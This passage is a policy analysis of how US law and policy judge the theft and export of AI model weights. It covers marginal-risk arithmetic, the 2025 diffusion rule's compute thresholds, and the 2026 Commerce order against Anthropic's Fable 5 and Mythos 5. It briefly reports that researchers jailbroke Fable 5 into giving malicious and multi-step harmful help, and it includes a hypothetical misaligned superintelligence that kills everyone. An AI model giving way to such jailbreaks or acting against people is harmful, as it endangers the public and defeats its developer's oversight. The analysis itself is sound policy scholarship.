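The US government adopted the same idea soon afterwards. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, received 332 public comments and published its findings in July 2024. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) covered large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. For such models, the report's opening chapter, NTIA's *Background*, counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

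- It is greater for models with openly available weights than for similar closed models.
- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the report's definition, such as much smaller ones.
- It comes from future open models and exceeds the risk from those already available.

The last condition sets a baseline that moves as each new open model joins those already available. NTIA included it because a restriction works best on models that are still private.

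NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever doing so. It also admitted that this problem might persist, because evidence of a danger may appear only after someone has built or released a model that poses it. It proposed monitoring closed models as an early warning. NTIA's *Recommendations* used the term "policymaking runway" for the time it takes an open model to match a capability that a closed model has reached. Recent estimates put this at only a few months, and a thief who posted a stolen frontier model online would eliminate it.

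### Why marginal risk is a third question

Neither test measures marginal risk, which, as applied to open models, compares a model with what anyone can get. The absolute hazard test compares a stolen model with a fixed threshold, and the relative advantage test compares it with one thief's alternatives.

| Question | Can the answer change when a rival privately builds an equal? | Can the answer change when someone publishes an equal? |
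|---|---|---|
| Is the model dangerous? | No | No |
| Would the theft give this rival an edge? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the model add to what anyone can get? | No | Yes |

Let *O* be the capability of the best open-weight model. A state can always download that model, so its baseline *B* is at least as high as *O*. It follows that

*C* − *B* ≤ *C* − *O*.

The rival's gain from a theft can't be greater than the gap between the stolen model and the best open one, and it can be much smaller. Suppose the stolen model scores 80, the best open model scores 60 and the rival has a private model that scores 78. The rival gains only 2 points, while a criminal group with no model of its own gains 20. An assessment of marginal risk would include the danger from the criminals, but one based on the rival's advantage would not.

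If *O* rises to 80, neither the rival nor the criminals gain any capability from the theft. US export control law has used a similar comparison to exempt closed models weaker than the best open ones.

Marginal *risk* is narrower than this gap in capability, because a model can be far better than anything available and add no danger. The chip-design model would give a rival state an edge while adding almost nothing to the risks that Kapoor and colleagues discuss, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud. NTIA defined marginal risk more broadly. Its *Public Safety* chapter covers automated cyberattacks and help for non-experts seeking weapons, while *Geopolitical Considerations* covers advantages for rival states. The agency feared that rivals could use American open models to save on training, improve their armed forces and avoid the effects of US chip controls, but it described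 the size of the effect as unknown.

The concern about rivals was stronger in 2024, when many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries. The best open models are now Chinese, so an American open model that was no better than those would give China little it doesn't already have, although the model could still be dangerous.

### How a moving baseline can hide a growing danger

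Each new open model raises *O*, so the next one adds less. Critics of marginal risk object that the baseline keeps rising this way until hardly anything counts as an added risk.

Suppose the hazard threshold is 70, the best open model scores 60, and developers may publish anything that improves on the best open model by no more than 5 points. They publish models that score 64, 68, 72 and 76, in that order. Each adds 4 points and so is acceptable, but the last two are above the hazard threshold. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that every model can look only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

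A forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that developers can pass such a test by taking smaller steps, and that the steps add up across companies. If ten companies each increase the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. Williams and colleagues also describe a more sudden danger, in which one careless developer lowers the standard for everyone because its competitors can then relax their safeguards without appearing to add much risk.

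A commenter on the post gave an example in which the marginal risk is small *because* the total is so large. Suppose that each developer has an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI capable of killing everyone, and that whichever system comes first has a 90% chance of being badly enough misaligned to do so. With *n* independent developers, the chance of catastrophe is

0.9 × (1 − 0.2^*n*).

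| Developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 percentage points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer could truthfully claim to add less than 3 percentage points to the risk, even though nobody should accept the situation. The example uses deliberately extreme numbers and concerns AI that acts against everyone, not theft. But the same arithmetic applies whenever any one of several models could cause the harm on its own.

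Courts have also faced this problem. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill without exposure at its mine. Some legal systems would still hold every operator liable, because otherwise none would be responsible for an illness they caused together.

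If a thief publishes a stolen model, *O* also rises to that model's level. The next developer with a similar model can then argue that losing it would add nothing, using another company's poor security to excuse its own.

### Replies to the ratchet objection

One reply is to keep marginal risk but fix the date of the baseline, for example by comparing every new model with the tools available in 2023. In the numerical example, the baseline would stay at 60. If the largest acceptable increase were 10 points, the models scoring 64 and 68 would pass and the one scoring 72 would not. In general, a fixed baseline *O*₀ and a maximum increase *d* are equivalent to a hazard threshold of

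*H* = *O*₀ + *d*.

A fixed date therefore stops the ratchet by turning marginal risk back into a kind of absolute test.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, says in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that a fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it raises three objections. A fixed baseline could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others ignored it. Those developers might not be able to keep to it without common standards across the industry or between countries. Real-world threats also change, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. The Forum's members would be subject to a fixed baseline, which is a reason for some caution about the first two objections. The third is sound, but a government could deal with it by adjusting the threshold when defences improve, without adjusting it merely because someone has published a more dangerous model.

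Others would limit the role of marginal risk in release decisions. According to NTIA, publishing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems exist. The agency also wanted to avoid treating open models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. Kapoor and colleagues likewise said that their six steps were not a complete method for deciding on a release, because the steps do not include weighing benefits against risks or accounting for unknown dangers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and the circumstances of a release, rather than on the precedent of earlier releases.

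Safety is hardest to demonstrate for frontier models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, though sympathetic to open models, accepts that people understand the risks of older models much better and that a developer may be unable to withdraw an open model after discovering a dangerous ability. This also makes thefts hard to judge, because a stolen model gives the thief the greatest advantage when it is new, which is also when its developer knows least about its hazards.

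A moving baseline can legitimately guide how a developer divides its security spending. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* notes that if other countries able to build such models do not restrict their weights, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. This is no longer hypothetical, so an American developer could reasonably shift spending from protecting a model no better than a free Chinese one to protecting its newest model.

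Two comparisons with other dangerous work support different conclusions. *marginal risk is bs* imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. A second laboratory just as careless would not excuse the first. But Williams and colleagues note that people sometimes treat the extra risk from one more laboratory as low if several already work with the same virus. Those laboratories are strictly regulated, but AI companies mostly are not.

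The ratchet objection is much stronger against a policy for a whole industry than against one company's judgment about an old model. A developer deciding how well to guard a model cannot undo another company's release, so it can reasonably take that release into account. But a group of developers, or a government that regulates them, can influence what becomes available next. If they treat the current baseline as fixed at every step, they will ignore the cumulative effect of their own decisions.

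### Joining the tests with "and" or "or"

A government or developer could use both tests together. Under an "and" rule, a theft matters strategically only if the model is dangerous and gives a rival state an edge. Under an "or" rule, either condition is enough.

| Theft | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| A rival state steals a dangerous model that it cannot match | Strategic | Strategic |
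| A rival state steals a dangerous model that it can already match | Not strategic | Strategic |
| A rival state steals a harmless model that speeds up chip design | Not strategic | Strategic |
| A criminal group steals a dangerous model | Not strategic | Strategic |
| A rival state steals an old customer-service model | Not strategic | Not strategic |

The "and" rule keeps the list of protected models short. Suppose a developer has 20 models, of which 4 are dangerous, 6 would give a rival an edge, and 3 fall in both groups. The developer has to guard only 3 models under the "and" rule but 4 + 6 − 3 = 7 under the "or" rule, which is a large difference if the protection has to stop the best state hackers.

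But the "and" rule excludes every theft by a criminal group and every theft of a valuable but safe model. It also makes a developer's security depend on its rival's progress. On the timeline, the developer would stop giving the month-0 model special protection after month 3, because stealing it would then save the rival less than three months. The model would still be dangerous, and criminals or terrorists might have nothing like it. If the developer overestimated the rival's progress, it could end the protection even sooner.

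The "or" rule errs in the opposite direction, by protecting too many models. A model above the threshold stays on the protected list even after anyone can download an equally capable one, unless someone raises the threshold because defences have improved. The relative test also adds harmless models, and without a reasonable minimum advantage it would add nearly every new frontier model. A developer with a limited budget might then divide it among too many models, leaving the most important ones less secure than they would be under the "and" rule.

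Measurement errors affect the two rules differently. Suppose that each test misses 20% of the cases it should flag and flags 10% of the cases it should not, and that their errors are independent.

| Error | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a theft that really meets both tests | 1 − 0.8² = 36% | 0.2² = 4% |
| Counting a theft that really meets neither test | 0.1² = 1% | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |

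The "or" rule is therefore much safer when a missed theft would do far more damage than a false alarm, and the "and" rule is better when false alarms are very damaging. In practice the errors are not fully independent, because both tests use the stolen model's capability, *C*. A developer that underestimates *C*, perhaps because the model performs worse in tests than in real use, may wrongly conclude both that the model is harmless and that a rival already has one as good. The "or" rule would then miss more than 4% of such thefts.

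## Which test does US export control law use?

Export control law, which governs what companies may send to foreigners, is the closest thing the United States has to an official test for AI models. It cannot directly stop theft, but it shows which models officials think other countries should not have, and officials justified the first rule on model weights partly by the risk of theft. They gave the models' dangers as the reason for that rule and used the availability of similar models to set its limits.

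### What Congress wrote in 2018

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports of civilian technology that could harm national security. The president acts mainly through the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. The Act's *Statement of policy* lists the purposes of the controls, and three phrases in it are relevant to the two tests.

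| Phrase in the Act | What an official would have to find out | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country | How much the item would add to what that country has | Relative advantage |
| The United States must "maintain its leadership" in science and technology | How far ahead the country is | Relative advantage |
| Technologies "capable of being used to pose a serious national security threat" | What someone could do with the item | Absolute hazard |

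The first phrase corresponds to the thief's gain, *C* − *B*, because an item contributes little to a country that already has its equal. It is narrower than the general relative test because only military potential counts. A model that helped a rival design better chips would qualify if the chips strengthened its armed forces, but a model that only made its shops more efficient would not. The phrase also covers only countries, so it doesn't apply to a criminal group that keeps a stolen model to itself.

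The second phrase concerns the victim's lead. A control can protect that lead by keeping technology from competitors, but it can also weaken it, because lost foreign sales leave American companies with less money for research. Congress recognised this risk and told officials to keep evaluating how controls affect American leadership, and to use controls only as far as necessary and only after considering the cost to the economy.

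Congress did not rank the three phrases or attach numbers to them. An administration can therefore base a control on either test, and the same Act has supported very different policies.

### The first control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. The rule limited exports of both advanced chips and model weights. For weights, it added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of controlled civilian items. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations.

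A company would need a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. Officials would normally approve exports to 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and refuse most others. Companies based in those 18 places could often receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions. The rule placed no new limits on using a model through an app or over the internet, because users never receive the weights that way.

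BIS argued that sending weights abroad increases the risk that they will be stolen or diverted to someone other than the approved recipient, even when that recipient is a trustworthy company in an allied country. A file can be sent anywhere in the world instantly, so BIS wanted to examine the recipient's security before the weights left the country.

### Danger as the reason

According to the intelligence assessment that BIS cited, AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks, improve military and intelligence work, and assist human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. BIS added the example of a model that gives people without specialist training the protocols and troubleshooting they need to make a chemical or biological weapon. It also considered a scenario in which a terrorist organisation obtains the weights of an advanced model, and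 with them permanent access to everything the model can do. BIS warned that further spread would be hard to prevent after even one diversion.

These reasons mostly support the absolute test, including the argument that a stolen copy may leak to others. BIS also extended the control to closed models trained abroad on chips covered by US rules, reasoning that their weights would be just as dangerous. That would be an odd choice if BIS cared only about America's lead, although a rival could also narrow that lead by stealing from an ally.

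Relative advantage did play some part. A state gains much more than a terrorist group does from better military planning, and BIS had already restricted chip exports in 2022 to keep certain foreign armed forces from using AI for such planning. BIS also cited American leadership in the 2025 rule, but mainly as a reason to keep the controls narrow, noting that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

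One benefit BIS expected was time to understand each generation of models and develop protections before the weights spread. That aim is close to the condition *B* < *H* ≤ *C*, which holds when a theft gives someone a dangerous model earlier than they would otherwise have had one.

### Training compute as a substitute for capability

BIS treated training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, as a reasonable proxy for performance, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It did not set a threshold for how much a model could help with weapons or hacking.

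For a simple network with *N* weights and *D* pieces of training data, the rule's technical notes give the number of operations as

6 × *N* × *D*.

The 6 is the sum of two operations per weight to produce an output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The same formula gives a rough figure for many language models. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold, while one with a trillion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶, just above it.

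Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, so it can predict whether it will need a licence. But compute measures general ability better than it measures danger. If a developer replaced the biology and hacking material in a model's training data with something harmless, training would take as many operations as before, so the control would still apply even if the change had removed most of the hazard. A compute threshold therefore fits the relative test, which covers all kinds of useful ability, better than it fits the dangers that BIS cited to justify it.

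The technical notes also dealt with distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations spent training it. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10²⁵ operations on a new model, a fifth of them on answers from a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ to train. The new model's official total is at least

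2 × 10²⁵ + 2 × 10²⁶ = 2.2 × 10²⁶,

which puts it over the line even though the company did less than a tenth of that work itself. If the company published the new model's weights, however, the control would not apply at all.

### Availability as the boundary

BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations for two reasons. Government experts expected the next generation of models, trained with about that much compute, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS also considered it pointless to control weaker models, because they were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources. This second reason applied the old principle of foreign availability to model weights. BIS acknowledged that the weaker models had "shown concerning capabilities", so under a purely absolute test it would have had no reason to leave them out.

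The rule also left out open-weight models. In January 2025, BIS knew of none above the threshold, and it judged that for the time being their benefits outweighed their risks. Small companies could build products with them, and independent researchers could study their dangers and develop defences. BIS observed that closed weights benefit only the developer, those who make a deal with the developer, and those who steal the weights.

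The third exemption covered closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. BIS reasoned that anyone who wanted to use AI against the United States would have "no incentive" to divert such a model, since a better one was free to download.

The control therefore resembles the "and" rule, under which a model must both be dangerous and give a rival an edge. But the control's second condition compares a closed model with models anyone can download. If China secretly built a model as good as an American one, the American model would still be controlled, even though stealing it would give China no edge. In that respect, the exemption is closer to marginal risk than to the relative test.

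### How a model falls out of control

The exact terms of the third exemption are in Note 2 to entry 4E091, and they differ from BIS's own summary. Instead of comparing two models' abilities directly, Note 2 compares amounts of compute. Let *K* be the number of operations used to train a closed model. Let *M* be the number that someone would need, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one. The control covers the closed model only if

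*K* ≥ 10²⁶ and *K* ≥ *M*.

Suppose an American developer uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a closed model.

| What happens | *M* | Lowest compute the control covers | Status of the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer finishes the model | 0.8 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | Controlled |
| Another company publishes a stronger open-weight model | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | Not controlled |
| Researchers publish a method that halves the compute needed | Stays at 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | Not controlled |

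The closed model doesn't change, so if it could help someone build a weapon at the start, it still can at the end, but entry 4E091 no longer stops the developer from sending its weights abroad. In the third row, *M* would fall to 2 × 10²⁶ if BIS recalculated it, and the model would come back under control. BIS ruled this out to give exporters certainty, stating that the figure should not decrease as methods improve. The lower limit can therefore only rise, which makes it vulnerable to the ratchet objection to marginal risk.

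Comparing compute can also exempt the wrong models. Suppose a developer uses secret training methods to build a closed model that is better than the best open one, with only 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If *M* is 4 × 10²⁶, the control doesn't apply, although a thief would gain something from the weights. BIS believed that secret methods let closed developers get more ability from the same compute, so such cases would probably not be rare.

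Another difficulty is how Note 2 measures capability. It judges the best open model by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", in effect an average. An average can hide a gap in one ability, such as the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 in building attacks, so Note 2 could exempt a closed model from control even if a state hacking group had good reason to steal it.

Note 1 exempts people who start with an open-weight model and train it further in private, up to a limit. Summaries disagree about the limit because BIS gave two figures. Its introduction to the rule allows up to 2 × 10²⁵ additional operations. The regulatory text, which has legal force, allows up to 2.5 × 10²⁵, or 25% of the compute defined in Note 2, whichever is higher. The larger figure is a quarter of 10²⁶, so the smaller one is probably an error. In the example, once *M* reaches 4 × 10²⁶, a company could add up to 10²⁶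 operations of private training without bringing the result under control, which would be ample to turn a general model into one specialized for hacking.

In 2025 BIS judged the best open models to be less powerful than the best closed ones, so the exemptions left the most advanced closed models subject to export controls. Open models now trail closed ones by only a few months in general ability. If officials applied Note 2 today and compute tracked ability closely, many closed models would no longer be controlled within months of release, however dangerous they were.

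### A rule abandoned but still on the books

Companies never had to comply with the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. It called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said its decision would help the United States stay at the forefront of AI and keep its global dominance. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce also objected that the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements.

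These reasons come from the relative test, specifically the concern for American leadership. The Biden administration had treated leadership as a reason to keep the control narrow, and its successor treated it as a reason to have none. Neither quoted objection was about whether stolen weights could be dangerous. Both were about the rule as a whole, whose limits on chip exports affected far more companies than its entry for weights did.

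A year after announcing that it would not enforce the rule, Commerce had not removed it from the Code of Federal Regulations, though legal commentary often describes it as rescinded. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision dated May 12, found that the rule formally remained in effect and that Commerce had not completed the steps needed to repeal it. The decision also held that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

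BIS attempted a formal repeal once. It sent the White House a final rule on February 26, 2026, then withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Entry 4E091 was therefore still law in the spring of 2026, but a developer had no practical reason to follow it.

### The letter of June 12, 2026

A month after the GAO decision, Commerce imposed a much broader control on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards suitable for general use. Anthropic lifted some of them for Mythos 5, which it offered to fewer customers.

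Researchers soon found jailbreaks, or ways around Fable 5's safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that Britain's AISI got malicious answers to single questions within hours, and after two more days could sometimes make the model carry out several harmful steps in a row. It also reports that Amazon's researchers reportedly obtained information useful for cyberattacks, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called senior officials about it. The White House then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and Amodei declined, according to David Sacks.

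On the evening of June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either model. The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreigners living in the United States and working for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times (2026). Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

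Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a power in the 2018 Act to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never used this power before, according to an expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

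Lutnick's reasoning in the letter is better understood as an absolute hazard test, although naming rival intelligence services makes it sound like the relative test. He named those services as the most worrying recipients, but none of the published accounts describes him comparing the models with what they already had. The regulation he cited concerns who might obtain an item, whether or not it would give them an edge. He also excluded citizens of close allies.

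Lutnick could probably also have argued from relative advantage. AISI estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models were several months behind in cyber ability, so access to Mythos 5 might have given a Chinese service a real but temporary advantage. He offered no public evidence of such an advantage, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would make possible.

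### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) came out the same day. The company understood that the order stemmed from a jailbreak that essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and the company had confirmed that this ability was widely available, including in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also argued that no developer could currently prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases.

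Anthropic's argument is about marginal risk. It compared the jailbroken Fable 5 with what anyone could already use and found that the jailbroken model added little. The comparison is a fair answer to a complaint about online access, because an attacker Anthropic blocked could open an account with OpenAI instead.

However, it covers only what the jailbreak had produced so far. Finding a few minor flaws doesn't show the most Fable 5 could do, and AISI's researchers had already got further in some tests. Anthropic also did not claim GPT-5.5 could do everything Mythos 5 could. It had restricted who could use Mythos 5, so it evidently thought the full model needed more protection than Fable 5's safeguards alone provided.

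The argument is even weaker when applied to theft. A thief who can retrain the weights doesn't need a jailbreak, and an OpenAI account is not equivalent to a stolen copy because OpenAI can close the account. If Lutnick was right to worry about a partial jailbreak, he should have worried more about theft of the weights.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts soon backed Anthropic and asked the administration to lift the restrictions. On June 18, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a list of questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the worrying capability was unique to one developer or model, whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, also had it, and whether Commerce had judged every model by the same standard. They also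 asked for the factual basis of the military intelligence risk. Full answers would have allowed Congress to check both *C* and the baseline.

### The partial release and the withdrawal

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. In a June 26 letter, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations, writing that Anthropic had addressed risks that led to the order (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could use the model. Fable 5 remained under export control.

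The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. A test based only on what a model can do would be unlikely to produce that order, since the two versions share the same underlying model and Mythos 5 is easier to misuse. The difference was in who would use each version, because a short list of vetted organisations is much less likely than an anonymous public to pass a model's abilities to a foreign intelligence service.

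On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He based the decision on BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that public access would return the next day.

In return, Anthropic promised to let the government test frontier models before release and to share newly discovered jailbreaks quickly. It would also monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock, according to The Decoder, and work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. These measures make it harder to misuse a model that Anthropic is running. They have no effect on a stolen copy, so the withdrawal is not evidence that Commerce had come to regard theft of the weights as harmless.

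Commerce does not seem to have based either letter on what rivals had. In the 18 days between them, it did not announce that China had caught up or that an open-weight model had matched Mythos 5. It said it withdrew the control because of its evaluation of the current risk of diversion. Both tests concern how much it would matter if someone obtained the model, not how likely that is. The likelihood belongs to a separate decision about whether a developer's precautions are good enough.

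Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a similar explanation to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting because of a telephone call and said that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He did not publish the evaluation. Kessler also said that Commerce had not put the letter through interagency review and did not have to. He added that developers now knew that BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not cooperate voluntarily under the president's June executive order.

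### Whether access counts as an export

Lawyers disagreed about whether Lutnick had the power to issue the first letter. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Mayer Brown was more sceptical. The military intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, and the firm knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had also said that using software over the internet, without receiving its code or underlying technology, is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

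The government's best answer might be that access lets a foreign company distil the model, but according to the Harvard Law Review, this argument would probably fail. Export rules treat human-readable source code more strictly than the finished program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the program. By the same reasoning, a chat with a model probably doesn't count as a transfer of the model just because chats could be used to distil it.

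Weights are a simpler case. Rozenshtein regards them as the technology itself, so sending them abroad would be an export whatever a court decided about online access. But Commerce refuses to enforce the only general control written for weights, and other companies can't learn where the limit is from a private letter sent to one company. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that make a model a concern and publish a temporary control based on them. Developers could then check their models against a stated threshold, as they could under the diffusion rule.

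## Which test do US executive orders, agency warnings and bills use?

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order that depends on a classified capability threshold. It is one of several presidential documents, agency warnings and bills on protecting American models. Most of them open with statements about leadership and security that fit either test, so the operative words, which set out what officials should do and when, are a better guide to which test each one uses.

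A provision uses the absolute hazard test if it would stop applying to a model that lost its dangerous abilities, and the relative advantage test if it would stop applying once a rival had an equally good model. Some provisions would still apply after both changes.

### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) dealt with theft and danger in separate sections. The section on foreign intelligence committed the government to protecting American AI intellectual property "to maintain a lead in foundational capabilities". The memorandum required intelligence officials to find the weak points in the AI supply chain, and required the committee that reviews foreign investment to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques or "critical technical artifacts".

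Biden defined these artifacts as information that would make it much cheaper for someone other than the developer to recreate, attain or use a model's capabilities. Weights were the main example. The definition is close to the relative test because the saving depends on what the thief already has. But Biden didn't specify a thief or a minimum saving, so the weights of even a mediocre closed model could qualify.

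The section on danger used the absolute test. It directed the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release. The tests would assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously without human direction, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. The NSA would run classified cyber tests, and the Energy Department would test for nuclear and radiological risks. The Energy Department would also test versions retrained to perform better, which would give a more realistic idea of what a thief could do with the weights.

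If the institute found a model dangerous, it would tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but Biden did not order extra protection for the model's weights. A harmless model that was excellent at designing chips qualified for as much protection from foreign spies as one that could help build a weapon. For theft, then, the memorandum used the relative test. Its classified annex on adversaries' use of AI might have connected the two sections.

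### Trump's plan and memorandum

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 (AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) also put leadership first. It was fairly general about theft. According to *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders*, a law firm's summary, the plan called on the government, under the heading of protecting AI innovations, to work with industry to balance the spread of the technology against national security. That goal sets no condition that a model must meet before the government helps to guard it.

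The plan was more specific about the evidence that a relative test needs. It directed agencies to gather and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, which would help them estimate a rival's baseline, *B*. It also called for regular comparisons of how far American and rival security services had adopted AI. The comparisons would be useful if, as Mitre argued, adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first.

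However, the plan also encouraged American companies to publish model weights, while leaving the decision to them. It described open models as having "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers worldwide might adopt them as standards. This is a different kind of relative advantage, measured by how many people build on American models. The two kinds can conflict because publishing a model gives rivals the same capability as stealing it would. The conflict is milder now that the best open models are Chinese.

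In June 2026 Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave officials 120 days to partner with willing companies to help protect the country's "most cutting-edge AI technologies", including from distillation. The government might share threat intelligence, help vet staff, strengthen data centre security or support security research that companies could not do alone. This support is close to the public investment that Gekker and colleagues wanted.

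The memorandum's phrase "cutting-edge" compares a model with the frontier, regardless of what any particular thief has. This is not the absolute test, because a model that lost its dangerous abilities could still be cutting-edge and get this help. It is not purely relative either, because a model remains cutting-edge after a rival builds its equal. But it is a fairly good rough substitute for the relative test, since the best model usually gives a rival the most. Trump's stated aim of "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary was also relative, and it resembles Sullivan's policy of keeping the largest possible lead.

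### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on June 2, gives theft a prominent place in its purpose section. He wrote of "global AI dominance" and of protecting American ingenuity and intellectual property from adversaries. But the order's special treatment applies only to a "covered frontier model", and a model is covered based on its skill at hacking. The order told officials to develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to be covered.

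The order applies an absolute hazard test, but only to hacking. Coverage depends on the model's own hacking ability, so a dangerous model would remain covered after China matched it, and a model that had lost the ability would not be covered however much a rival wanted it. The order left out the biological, chemical and nuclear risks in Biden's memorandum, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

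The secrecy makes this classification less certain. Trump gave the NSA director no rule for choosing the threshold. The director could set it at the level where a model can damage a power grid, or just above the best Chinese open-weight model, and raise it whenever that model improves. The second choice would turn the benchmark into a moving baseline. Outsiders could not tell which choice the director had made. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, but it cannot check in advance, as it could under the diffusion rule, which published its compute threshold.

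Coverage also does little to prevent theft. A developer may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and may work with officials to select those partners. The order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk as conditions on the government's access, but it doesn't set a security standard for the developer's copy. Section 3 also bars the use of its provisions to create a mandatory licence.

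The early access is mainly for defence. Officials and operators of critical infrastructure could use a covered model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything as good. This is most useful while *B* < *H* ≤ *C*, when the model is dangerous and the likely attackers don't have an equally capable one. The order therefore uses an absolute test to trigger early access, though the value of that access depends partly on what rivals have.

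### The framework of August 2026

On August 4, White House staff showed leading AI companies the voluntary framework that the order had called for. The administration did not plan to publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, citing people briefed on the meetings, reported that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The sources said neither "state of the art" nor a national security risk was clearly defined. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported the same, citing a person familiar with the briefing.

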